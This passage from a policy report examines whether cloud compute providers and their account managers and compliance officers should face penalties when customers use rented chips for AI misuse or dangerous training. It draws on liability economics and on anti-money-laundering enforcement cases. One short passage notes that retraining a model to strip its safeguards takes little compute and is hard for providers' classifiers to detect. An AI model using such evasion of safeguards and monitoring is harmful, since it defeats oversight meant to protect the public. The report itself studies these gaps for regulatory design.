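Lu also considered the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people or companies to speak. Requiring providers to report plain facts, such as a customer's name and chip-hours, would probably be lawful. Requiring them to judge whether a model could be used for hacking would call for an opinion, so courts might examine it more strictly. Lu argued that forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. This argument is less certain, since courts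 protect computer code when it expresses ideas but not always when it simply performs a function. The best-known dispute of this kind, over the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple unlock an attacker's iPhone, ended without a ruling because the FBI found another way in.

Lu recommended limiting the duty to objective usage and transaction data and accepted that regulators would learn less about the actual danger. These limits apply to American authorities, so other countries could require more.

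### Misuse needs few chips

The records and readings that work for large training runs are of little help with misuse, because running a finished model takes far less computing power. Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Rahman and Tajdari ran DeepSeek-V3 and R1, two large openly released Chinese models, on machines with no more than eight chips. Renting eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips costs about $50 an hour, according to the *Orion-100B* announcement by Macrocosmos, a company that trains models across many separate computers. At that price, an attacker would spend about $1,200 for a full day, which would not attract attention at a large provider.

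Closer monitoring would not help much. A classifier can detect whether a customer is training a model, but the attacker isn't training one. A model searching a hospital's network for weaknesses uses power in much the same way whether a criminal or the hospital's own security team is running it. The difference is in the prompts and answers, which the provider usually cannot read. Users could also stay under any government threshold by spreading the work out. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that many small deployments in different places may together use as much computing as one large one, while each is too small to detect.

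Often the attacker is not the compute provider's customer. Someone who misuses a commercial chatbot has an account with the AI company that runs it, and the compute provider deals only with that company. The AI company can read the prompts and block the user. A cloud company that sells direct access to finished models may be able to do the same, but Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider.

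Providers are more useful after an attack, when their records can identify whoever rented the machine. An employee who ignored a police request for those records would be failing at a much clearer task than predicting the attack.

Dangerous development can also need little computing. Altering a finished model, for example by retraining it to remove its safeguards, takes far less than building one. Light retraining of this kind, which changes only a small part of a model, was the hardest disguised work for classifiers to detect. So providers' advantage in detection applies to large training runs, and much less to other work a law might count as dangerous development.

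### Where a refused customer could go

A provider that detects the danger and turns the customer away may only send them to another provider. Companies other than Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about a third of the $180 billion world market for cloud infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu compete with the American companies in some countries, and a US law on customer checks would not bind them when they use their own data centres abroad. Heim and colleagues thought their scheme depended on adoption by many countries, because AI work could otherwise move to wherever the rules were weakest.

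How much this matters depends on the size of the project. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and that the largest single site had the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2%. The reseller's 10,000 chips would be roughly one in 1,600 of the total. Not all the others are for rent, but a determined customer could probably find 10,000 elsewhere.

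A customer trying to match the leading developers would have fewer options. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and few companies can build or fill such sites. If a handful of providers refused, the customer could face a long delay. Each new application would also give another provider a chance to notice a problem, provided that the companies share information.

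Companies that own enough chips don't need an outside provider, so only their chip sellers or their own staff could act as gatekeepers. The largest could connect about a dozen of their own sites for one enormous training run, although they will probably build bigger single sites first, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

A training run can also be split among providers to avoid a threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that newer techniques make this more practical, though it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try. At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models. Computing for such runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a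 half years, but Epoch AI thought this unlikely because the groups training over the internet would struggle to gather enough chips.

Less ambitious projects are already feasible. In March 2026, *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, described Covenant 72B, a model that about 20 participants had trained over the internet with eight chips each. According to the newsletter, the model would have been pleasing to use in 2023 or 2024. Macrocosmos has since announced a larger distributed model with about 100 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A provider's refusal would therefore do little to stop a group satisfied with a model a few years behind the best.

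A compute provider's refusal does least to prevent misuse when the model has been openly released, because anyone who has downloaded it can run it on their own equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp ran models with up to 21 billion parameters on a single chip. No provider could take such a model back, and a refused user might lose only the time needed to find another machine.

### Verdicts on the six tests

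The case for penalising providers is much stronger for large training runs than for misuse, but it still depends on providers acting together. If the main providers checked large orders and told each other which ones they refused, evading the checks would be slow and expensive for anyone trying to train a leading model.

| Test | AI misuse | Dangerous AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm serious, and are penalties on the customer too weak? | Yes, if the attacker is anonymous or abroad | Yes for a hidden or foreign developer; less so for a known domestic company with a lot to lose |
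| Are the provider's own reasons to act too weak? | Partly: its terms ban crime, but a small account is rarely worth investigating | Yes: the order is worth millions, and other people would suffer most of the harm |
| Does refusal stop the project? | Rarely: a few chips are enough, and open models need no provider | It can delay a leading model if providers cooperate; it does little against smaller projects |
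| Can the provider detect the wrong at reasonable cost? | Not beforehand; afterwards it can help to identify the customer | Yes for the size of a large run, but not for its purpose or safeguards; poorly for light retraining |
| Can it tell honest customers from dishonest ones? | No, because their work looks the same from outside | Partly: few customers need a close check, but a good false identity may pass |
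| Should it refuse or report? | It should act on specific warnings and preserve its records | Both: it should withhold the chips until it knows the real user, and report attempts to hide that user |

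## How a personal penalty changes a decision

A compute provider acts only through its staff, so a penalty for approving a suspicious customer works only if it changes what some employee does. The law can fine the provider and let it discipline the employee, or penalise the employee directly. Economists usually start with the fine on the firm. A firm that must pay for the harm its employees cause has good reason to train them, watch them and dismiss the careless ones, and it often knows better than a court who was careless.

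Punishing employees as well as the firm therefore needs a further justification. Economists have found one when the firm cannot discipline its staff severely enough, when it cannot pay for the harm, and when its decision-makers want something other than what is good for it.

### Where a fine on the firm falls short

A firm has limited power to penalize its staff, because an employee it dismisses may soon find another job and one it sues may own little. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which an employee can cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm.

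1. If the employee is careless, the chance of an accident is 4%, so the expected harm is $20,000. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 worth of effort, and cuts the chance to 1% and the expected harm to $5,000. Care is clearly worthwhile.
2. The firm must pay for any accident, so it wants the employee to take care. But it cannot observe how careful the employee is, and the worst it can do after an accident is to withhold the year's wages.
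3. The employee will take the job only if it is worth $30,000 after the cost of any effort. For a careful employee, that means a wage of $32,323, which the firm pays only if no accident happens.
4. An employee who accepts this wage and takes no care expects to earn $31,030. That is more than $30,000, so the employee takes no care.
5. Now the state adds a $100,000 fine for causing an accident. The firm has to raise the wage to $33,333 to make up for the risk. A careless employee expects only $28,000 and a careful one still expects $30,000, so the employee takes care.

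The firm also gains from the fine on its employee. The fine lowers the total of wages and expected damages from $50,000 to $38,000 per employee, because expected damages fall by much more than wages rise. Polinsky and Shavell would then reduce the firm's own liability to $400,000. Otherwise the firm would pay for part of the harm twice, once in damages and once in wages, and its prices would be too high.

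A larger fine on the firm would not have the same effect as a personal penalty, because the firm already threatens the employee with the harshest penalties it can, and the state can threaten harsher ones. People rarely go to jail for failing to pay a civil judgment, but a court can often imprison someone who does not pay a criminal fine, so an offender may spend all their savings and borrow from relatives to pay it.

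The problem grows with the size of the harm. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, the harm is $1 million, and the firm can get its employee to take enough care only if the employee has at least $939,000 that the firm could seize. AI misuse could do a thousand times as much harm, and few account managers have even $939,000. A fine on the employee would also be too small. They thought prison could provide the missing incentive, as long as its cost to society was low enough.

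The firm may also be unable to pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares advanced AI to nuclear power, where an accident could do more harm than any industry could compensate. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it, but the damage could exceed that cap. Bankruptcy similarly limits what a small firm can lose. A provider worth $200 million loses everything whether a court orders it to pay $200 million or $2 billion, so the larger sum gives it no further reason to be careful.

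Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, thought this explained most of managers' personal liability for ordinary corporate wrongs. A rich firm pays on its managers' behalf, so their own liability matters mainly when the firm is poor. The argument therefore applies much better to the mid-sized provider in the reseller order than to Amazon or Microsoft.

### Staff who want something else

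Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, considered employees whose interests differ from their firm's. Making wrongdoing unprofitable for the firm would be enough if employees did only what was best for it, but an employee may break the law for a bonus even though the firm will lose far more than it gains. The firm therefore has to look for wrongdoing, and anything it finds may become evidence against it. If the penalty is the same however hard the firm looks, it may prefer to look less.

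Arlen and Kraakman therefore favoured a high penalty that the state would reduce for firms that monitor their staff, investigate and report what they find. A firm that did all three would still owe the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the harm were $10 million and the authorities caught one case in four, that firm would pay $40 million when caught, and a firm that had not done all three would pay more.

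A fine on the provider might make personal liability unnecessary for the account manager, whom the provider can watch and dismiss. It would do less to restrain the chief executive. Kraakman noted that fines on a firm may barely deter senior managers who break the law to save their own jobs, particularly when the firm is close to bankruptcy. The chief executive of a provider that had borrowed heavily to buy chips and could not find enough customers for them might be in that position.

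In other cases the wrongdoing benefits the firm. Mullin and Snyder (2005), in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, modelled crimes from which employees gain nothing directly and which they commit only because of how the firm pays them. They found that penalising the employee as well as the firm increases deterrence when the firm cannot pay a large enough fine. It also lets the state achieve the same deterrence with lower fines overall, so a court that convicts an innocent firm by mistake is less likely to bankrupt it.

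The reseller order is closer to this case. The account manager wants the $60,000 commission the provider offers and doesn't care what the hidden user does with the chips. If the provider expects an $8 million profit and an average fine of $2 million, as in the earlier example, it does better when the account manager ignores the warning signs, and it has no reason to discipline anyone for bringing in the order. A personal penalty may then be the main deterrent to the sale, and the provider would gain by weakening that penalty.

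### The account manager's calculation

An employee who weighs gain against expected penalty, as in Becker's model of crime, will refuse a customer if:

chance that the customer is bad × chance of punishment × personal loss > gain from approving

The chance of punishment is the chance that the authorities discover that an employee approved a bad customer and penalise that employee for it. The personal loss includes any fine, the earnings lost to a trade ban, legal costs, and whatever the employee would pay to avoid prison. Money from an employer or insurer reduces this loss.

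The table applies the rule to the account manager in the reseller order, who would gain $60,000. The percentages and the $500,000 loss are illustrative.

| Situation | Chance that the customer is bad | Chance of punishment | Personal loss | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | 2% | 5% | $500,000 | $500 | Approve |
| Warning signs | 50% | 30% | $500,000 | $75,000 | Refuse |
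| Warning signs, weak enforcement | 50% | 10% | $500,000 | $25,000 | Approve |
| Warning signs, employer pays 80% of the loss | 50% | 30% | $100,000 | $15,000 | Approve |

Without warning signs, the personal loss would have to exceed $60 million for the account manager to refuse the order. Warning signs change two of the numbers. An evasive answer about who will use the chips makes it more likely that the customer is bad, and a record of that answer makes it easier to prove that the account manager should have refused.

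Personal penalties therefore depend on the provider having good ways to find and record warning signs, such as enhanced due diligence or software that compares a customer's stated purpose with its actual use. Harsher penalties are a poor substitute for detection because, if the authorities punished one bad approval in ten, the account manager would have to face a loss of more than $1.2 million to be deterred, even with the warning signs.

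The account manager would also refuse the suspicious order, even with 80% of the loss reimbursed, if the provider paid a commission of $10,000 instead of $60,000. A regulator that limited commissions on orders large enough to need the full check might achieve as much as one that prosecuted account managers, and at lower cost.

The formula also shows how the fault standard affects the decision. If the law punishes only employees who knew about the hidden user, the account manager has no reason to ask the reseller who will use the chips, because a reassuring answer would change nothing and a worrying one would mean giving up the $60,000. A law that also punishes carelessness or deliberate avoidance of knowledge removes the advantage of not asking, because the failure to ask can itself be the offence.

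Strict liability would give the compliance officer, who earns nothing from a sale, a reason to refuse every order. Even an order with no warning signs would cost the officer an expected $500, so an officer who approved 200 such orders a year would expect to lose $100,000. If the law punished only carelessness, an officer who had made the required checks could approve these orders without risking a penalty.

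Polinsky and Shavell also recommended strict liability for the firm and fault-based liability for its employees. An employee who meets the required standard of care faces no penalty, which is a stronger incentive than a penalty that only becomes less likely with more care. If the threat works, almost everyone meets the standard and the state seldom has to imprison anyone. The firm still pays for any remaining harm, so its prices reflect the risks of its business.

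They warned that mistakes by the courts weaken the case for penalising employees at all. If courts sometimes punish careful employees, others will take too much care or avoid useful business. Suppose courts blamed careful compliance officers a tenth as often as strict liability would. An officer's expected loss on each ordinary order would be $50, so an officer who gained nothing from approving it would still have a reason to refuse.

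Employees will not follow the formula exactly. It depends on how likely they think they are to be found out, and some will underestimate this. A regulator that catches many people but never publicises the cases will deter fewer people than it would if employees knew how often it caught offenders.

### When somebody else pays

Indemnification, the employer's payment of an employee's penalty or legal costs, can undo the effect of a personal penalty without any change in the law. In the table, the account manager approves the suspicious order when the provider covers 80% of the loss, and would do so with any coverage above 20%. Most US states let companies cover their staff's legal costs, settlements and fines, according to Mullin and Snyder. State laws exclude wilful crimes, but the exclusion is easy to get around because some federal crimes require little proof of intent, and a conviction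 for one of these does not establish that the employee acted in bad faith. The company also does not have to report the payment to the government.

Insurance covers much of the remaining risk. In a 2002 survey that Mullin and Snyder cite, 98% of US companies with more than 500 shareholders had insurance for their directors and officers. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found that directors who do not work for the company day to day have rarely paid anything out of their own pockets for failing to oversee it, even in the United States. This is weaker evidence about an account manager, who is not a director or officer and may have no such insurance.

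*Director Liability Protection, Earnings Management, and Audit Pricing* (2015) found that liability laws still mattered when insurance removed most of directors' financial risk, and suggested that directors may want to avoid the time and expense of a lawsuit. Insurance also does not remove the risk of prison or a trade ban.

One response is to ban indemnification. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has required some defendants to promise in settlements not to recover their penalties from an employer or insurer. The economists Polinsky and Shavell would instead allow both indemnification and insurance, as long as the firm and its employee together pay for the whole harm. The firm would then bear the cost of any carelessness this protection encouraged, so it would have good reason to limit the protection.

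Mullin and Snyder reached a similar conclusion about crimes that profit the firm. Courts sometimes convict honest people, and an honest firm can reassure its staff by promising to pay their penalties if this happens. Banning such promises makes crime more expensive for dishonest firms, but in Mullin and Snyder's model it burdens honest firms proportionately more. The state could deter the crime more cheaply by raising fines.

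They found one good reason to ban employers from paying these penalties. Prosecutors can offer an employee a lower penalty in return for evidence against the firm, but the offer is worthless to someone whose employer will pay the penalty. This exception could matter a great deal at a compute provider, where there may be no record of what the reseller said on the telephone. If the provider promises to pay the account manager's fine, the manager has one less reason to tell anyone about the call.

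A reasonable compromise would let the provider pay for an employee's legal defence, and for a fine if the employee made the required checks. It would forbid the provider from paying if the employee had ignored a recorded warning. Even this would be hard to enforce, because the provider could raise the employee's next bonus instead.

### Bankers with more or less to lose

No study has measured the effect of personal penalties at compute providers. The closest evidence comes from banks and other companies where the amount managers or owners stood to lose suddenly rose or fell, or was higher than for similar people elsewhere.

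In New England after the Civil War, new marital property laws protected some of a couple's wealth from the husband's creditors if the couple married after their state passed its law. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks by when their managers had married. Between 1867 and 1880, banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more, admitted losses more slowly, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

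This is good evidence that a personal stake changes decisions, because a banker's wedding date probably had little to do with how the bank was run. It also concerns the people who approved the loans. But these bankers could expect to lose money almost automatically if the bank failed. At a compute provider, the harm falls mostly on strangers, and the authorities may never trace it to the person who approved the customer, so the chance of punishment in the formula is much lower.

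Until the 1930s, the shareholders of many American banks had "double liability". If the bank failed, they lost their investment and could also have to pay up to the face value of their shares. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that banks in states with this rule took less risk, although the rule did not keep them stable when many banks were in trouble at once.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate et al., 2021) compares state-regulated banks during the Great Depression that were similar in size and close together but had different liability rules. Banks whose shareholders had only ordinary limited liability had a 29% higher rate of distress, which included closures, forced sales and emergency fundraising. The economists suspected that most of the effect came from directors and managers, who typically owned a large share of the bank and so had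 much more to lose.

Evidence from New Jersey is less encouraging. National banks there had double liability, while state-chartered banks did not. In Liberty Street Economics' *“Skin in the Game,” Depositor Discipline, and Bank Risk Taking* (2018), three economists reported that the two groups held similar amounts of cash and capital between 1926 and 1929, so double liability had not obviously made banks more cautious during the boom. In the crisis, the national banks lost about 1.5% of their deposits every six months, while the state banks lost 3.7%. The economists concluded that depositors with a further claim on shareholders watched their banks less closely.

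The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Aldunate and colleagues also found no difference in borrowing or cash just before the Depression. They suggested that the banks differed in how risky their loans were or in how much they gambled after their first losses, both of which are harder to see in a balance sheet. The New Jersey result is still a useful warning for compute providers, because once somebody's career depends on a check, the other people who could have noticed a problem may stop looking.

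### Nevada's lighter rule

In 2001 Nevada limited the liability of company directors and officers for breaching their duties to the company. *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) explains that, unless a company chose otherwise, they would be liable only if the breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. The change took effect without a shareholder vote, so it applied even to companies that had not asked for it.

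*Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (Donelson and Yust, 2014) compared Nevada companies with others before and after the change. The Nevada companies lost value, especially where investors had little other protection. Their operating results worsened, their chief executives' pay depended less on performance, and they had to correct more errors in their published accounts. If managers took less care once only deliberate wrongdoing could cost them money, one would expect more honest errors.

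Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, disputes the fall in value, arguing that Donelson and Yust used limited data and misunderstood the law's effect on Nevada firms. In Eldar's sample of 106 Nevada companies, share prices did not fall when the state passed the law. Small companies that chose to incorporate in Nevada may have benefited, because they faced fewer lawsuits and hostile takeovers.

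For compute providers, the accounting errors matter more than the dispute over share prices. A lighter rule could let a provider save money on careful checks, which would benefit its shareholders but expose the public to more risk. Eldar accepts that Nevada firms correct their accounts more often but does not think this proves that Nevada's law harms shareholders.

The Nevada evidence is also limited because it concerns liability to the company and its shareholders, who have an interest in suing when they lose money. Nobody with a similar interest watches a compute provider's customer checks. Nevada has extended its liability protection to controlling shareholders, and Texas now lets companies adopt a version of it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Nevada v. Delaware* (2026).

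### Directors who resign

The formula assumes that the employee stays in the job and decides on the next order, but a person who faces a large penalty and a small gain can also leave. India's Companies Act of 2013 tested this. It made independent directors, who sit on the board but do not run the company, personally liable for wrongdoing that they knew about and agreed to, or that happened because they had not been diligent. Before that, the law held only managers liable.

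Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, studied companies on India's National Stock Exchange from 2009 to 2016. The share of independent directors leaving each year rose from 10.2% to 13.9%, mainly because more resigned before their terms ended. Departures did not rise significantly among inside directors, whose liability had not changed. More independent directors left companies that faced a high risk of lawsuits or were hard to monitor. More independent directors also gave up all their directorships at once.

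Directors with a poor attendance record were more likely to leave, and those who stayed attended more meetings. But experts also left in greater numbers. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen estimated from the stock market's reaction to director replacements that the companies lost 1.16% of their value.

India is a useful case because directors had few ways to offset the penalty. The law prohibited companies from indemnifying independent directors for corporate wrongdoing, insurance was uncommon, and regulations capped directors' pay. India introduced other governance reforms at about the same time, but Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen checked the main alternative explanations with a law firm's help and concluded that they did not explain the departures.

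American studies give mixed results. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* finds that companies recruited better independent directors after a federal appeals court made securities class actions harder to bring in 1999, although only among some kinds of candidate. This fits the Indian result. But when a Delaware court made it easier to sue directors over their own pay, affected companies appointed more qualified or better connected people to the committees that set it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) reports this finding and suggests that companies wanted better members to avoid lawsuits, or that people without expertise were unwilling to serve.

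Companies in Delaware could still offer directors generous pay and insurance, which were limited in India. A compute provider that can raise its compliance officers' pay may therefore keep good ones despite the threat of a penalty, while a smaller provider might struggle to. Compliance officers also depend on their jobs far more than independent directors, who may attend only a few meetings a year. Officers would probably be less likely to resign than the Indian directors, and might instead protect themselves by refusing more customers.

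### Senior managers of British banks

The closest existing model for a compute provider is probably Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016. It gives each senior manager written responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament dropped an early plan to make managers prove that they had taken such steps. Firms may not pay these fines for their staff.

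The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks' financial soundness, surveyed firms and interviewed senior managers for an evaluation published in 2020. The great majority of firms reported better behaviour. This is weak evidence of deterrence because firms had a reason to sound positive to their own supervisor, and no comparable group of British banks remained outside the regime.

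Individual cases are better evidence of what regulators can prove. In 2023 the Authority fined the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB £81,620 over a 2018 computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. The officer had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its outside supplier properly. A regulator could ask similar questions of an executive at a compute provider who never checked how staff vetted resellers. But TSB's failure was obvious within hours, while a provider might never learn that a hidden user had trained a model on its chips.

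In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed reforms intended to halve the regime's burden. They wanted to move the certification rules, which require firms to check each year that staff in certain risky jobs are fit to do them, out of legislation and into more flexible regulations. They also wanted fewer senior roles to need a regulator's approval in advance. Senior managers would still have a duty to take reasonable steps, so the government was objecting mainly to the cost of the paperwork.

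## What happened when anti-money-laundering officers were punished

American banks, brokers and money-transfer companies must each appoint someone to run their anti-money-laundering (AML) programme. This officer does much of what Egan and Heim would ask of a compliance officer at a compute provider. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, listed a broker's duties in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), a settlement with Canaccord Genuity. The broker must understand what each customer wants an account for, judge how risky the customer is and keep watching the account. It must also train its staff and have the programme independently tested. If it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime or has no lawful purpose, it generally has 30 days to send FinCEN a suspicious activity report.

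An AML officer, like the compliance officer in the reseller order, works mostly from information from other departments, some of which earn money from the customer.

The Bank Secrecy Act punishes "willful" violations. In civil cases, according to FinCEN, the government need only show reckless disregard or willful blindness, and a person can be liable without knowing that the conduct was illegal. Criminal cases are harder to prove. *Individual Liability*, a 2020 briefing by the law firm O'Melveny, explains that prosecutors must establish specific intent and enough control over events to cause the violation.

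### MoneyGram's list of 49 outlets

Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money-transfer company, from 2003 to 2008, and ran its fraud and anti-money-laundering departments. During those years, swindlers told people, many of them elderly, that they had won a lottery or qualified for a loan and had to send a fee through MoneyGram to collect the money. Some of the outlets that paid out the fees were complicit in the fraud.

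Haider later admitted much of what happened next, according to the Manhattan federal prosecutors' press release, *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*. By March 2007 he had a draft policy for closing outlets with a high risk of fraud. The sales department objected, and MoneyGram did not adopt it while he worked there. In April 2007 the head of the fraud department sent him spreadsheets on 49 Canadian outlets that, over six months, had accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud on MoneyGram transfers to Canada. Four of them had drawn 150 complaints and cost customers more than $300,000. They were run by James Ugoh, who later pleaded guilty to fraud-related crimes. Haider had the authority to close all 49 outlets but left the vast majority open. He had also set up the programme so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally did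 not receive the fraud department's figures.

In December 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider, and prosecutors sued to collect it and to bar him from the financial industry. Haider argued that the Act places the duty to run an AML programme on "financial institutions", not on their staff. In January 2016 a federal judge in Minnesota rejected this argument. As Crowell & Moring explained in *Former Chief Compliance Officer Can Be Held Personally Liable for AML Violations* (2016), the Act's general penalty clause covers any "partner, director, officer, or employee" who wilfully violates it, with two exceptions that do not include the programme duty. Haider also objected that FinCEN had fined him without a hearing. The judge answered that he would not have to pay until the government proved its case at a trial.

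Haider settled before trial, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In May 2017 he agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at money-transfer companies for three years. He did not admit to a wilful violation. MoneyGram had forfeited $100 million in 2012, according to Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017).

The case against Haider is among the strongest against any individual in the AML record, because he had a list of suspects and the power to act on it. A compute provider could have a similar list if a few resellers caused most of its monitoring alerts.

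### Capped alerts at U.S. Bank

The person in charge can also prevent such a list from existing. U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts produced by its software for flagging suspicious transactions. The bank had more than $340 billion in assets and only about 30 anti-money-laundering investigators, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Penalizes Individual Banker for Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Program Failures*. Internal communications suggested that the bank based the caps on staff numbers, with little regard to risk. FinCEN concluded that the bank had failed to file thousands of reports on time.

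Michael LaFontaine held senior compliance posts at the bank from 2005 to 2014, the last as chief operational risk officer. In a 2009 memo, an AML officer warned him that the bank was investigating too few alerts. Another warning in 2010 described staffing as "dangerously thin". In 2013 two colleagues prepared slides for the chief executive that listed the caps first among the AML problems. FinCEN found that LaFontaine reviewed the slides but did not raise the caps at the meeting. O'Melveny, comparing the case with the bank's own settlement, noted that the chief compliance officer had deleted references to the caps and added good news. In 2014 a new AML officer went over LaFontaine's head, and the bank began to fix the problem after its regulator asked questions and someone complained internally.

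LaFontaine had argued for replacing the system entirely and had obtained the money to do so. FinCEN considered this inadequate and in March 2020 imposed a $450,000 penalty on him. This was the first time FinCEN had penalised a bank compliance officer for this kind of failure, and the bank had already settled with several authorities for a combined $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*.

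FinCEN's case would have been weaker if it had relied only on the shortage of investigators, since a compliance officer rarely has the final say on the budget. It is much easier to blame one person for hiding the problem from the people who set the budget. A compute provider could repeat the mistake without meaning any harm, by adjusting its monitoring software until it raised only as many alerts as three employees could close in a day.

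### Unread reports at Canaccord

Canaccord Genuity was one of the five largest American dealers in low-priced shares that do not trade on an exchange, which are easy to manipulate. Between 2018 and 2022 it handled nearly $70 billion of trades in shares priced below five dollars. It relied on daily reports to flag suspicious trades, but staff left some reports unread for months or years.

Diane Daly was the firm's AML officer for most of the period from 2018 to 2024. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, had cautioned the firm about its monitoring in 2014, 2017 and 2018, and FinCEN noted that the AML officer knew about all three warnings. Daly left the reviews to a trading compliance group, which referred twenty suspicious cases in four years. FINRA (2025) found that such a low number, at a firm with so much trading in low-priced shares, should have alerted Daly that the group was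 not doing its job. In June 2025 Daly accepted a deferred $10,000 fine and a 12-month suspension from supervisory posts and the AML officer's role.

Nicholas Lorenzo, who led the group, accepted a $5,000 fine and a nine-month suspension from supervisory posts. He had assigned reports to staff without recording who was responsible for which. When one reviewer admitted to being behind on two types of report, Lorenzo assumed that the backlog was limited to those two types and the previous month. He did not check the software's log of who had opened each report. Daly and Lorenzo neither admitted nor denied the findings. FINRA had to show only that they had not taken reasonable steps, which is closer to carelessness than to the recklessness that FinCEN must show.

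A log that nobody at the firm could alter was decisive against a junior member of the group. In *Department of Enforcement v. Jose L. Centeno* (2024), a FINRA panel found that this reviewer had been responsible for 3,063 reports and had marked 979 as reviewed on only 60 days. FINRA charged the reviewer with falsifying 383 of those, typically by marking a report as reviewed after a few seconds, though a report could contain thousands of transactions. The reviewer blamed poor training and supervision, and received a 12-month suspension and a $10,000 fine, the same fine as the AML officer. Lying to a regulator is a different offence from failing to notice that a team has stopped working, but the AML officer had the authority to fix the problem.

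The firm settled nine months after Daly and Lorenzo did. In March 2026 it accepted an $80 million penalty, of which $40 million went towards parallel settlements with FINRA and the Securities and Exchange Commission and $5 million was suspended. Caballero, Connor and colleagues (2026) reported in *FinCEN Imposes Record Penalty on Broker-Dealer* that four employees, all with other duties and none with AML experience, had been reviewing more than 100 kinds of report. The firm had failed to file at least 160 suspicious activity reports, and FinCEN found that it had saved a significant amount by underspending. None of the three authorities charged an individual in the 2026 actions.

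### Prison for Binance's founder, then a pardon

Haider, LaFontaine and Daly were employees who failed to resist their employers, but Changpeng Zhao founded and owned his company, Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2023 he pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective AML programme there. Binance had never sent FinCEN a suspicious activity report, although it should have reported more than 100,000 transactions. Its chief compliance officer, Samuel Lim, had written in an internal chat that certain customers were "here for crime".

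Binance pleaded guilty as well and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. FinCEN's share was $3.4 billion, far above its other penalties, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FinCEN Sets the Bar Higher, Again* (2026). Zhao paid a $50 million fine and stepped down as chief executive. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, and in April 2024 the judge sentenced him to four months. Lim paid $1.5 million to settle a civil case.

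In October 2025 President Trump pardoned Zhao, who had already served his four-month prison sentence. Seven months earlier, Trump had pardoned the founders of BitMEX, another exchange with an AML conviction. Although Zhao's pardon came after his release, it changes what the next founder can expect. Such pardons are available mainly to people rich or prominent enough to get a president's attention, so an account manager at a mid-sized compute provider would have little hope of one.

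### Star's executives and its directors

The Australian case is the most useful for deciding how far up a company personal liability should go. Star Entertainment, a casino company, did business with Suncity, a "junket" operator that brought wealthy gamblers to its casinos. In December 2022 ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, sued eleven of Star's current and former directors and executives over how they had handled the risk of money laundering and criminal activity.

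Two former Star Entertainment executives settled. In February 2025 Gregory Hawkins, the former chief casino officer, accepted a A$180,000 penalty and an 18-month ban from managing companies. Harry Theodore, the former chief financial officer, accepted a A$60,000 penalty and a nine-month ban, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). The other nine defendants went to trial. On 5 March 2026 the Federal Court found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duties, but it cleared all seven non-executive directors, as ASIC reported in *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026).

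Bekier and Martin lost because they had chosen not to end or suspend the relationship with Suncity, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher (2026). The directors won because courts judge directors on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a standard explained in HopgoodGanim's *High stakes governance*. In the reseller order, a similar rule would probably protect a chief executive who had never heard of the reseller, unless company records showed that warnings had reached senior executives. The rule would also give executives a motive to keep bad news from the board, although an executive who did so would personally take on more of the risk.

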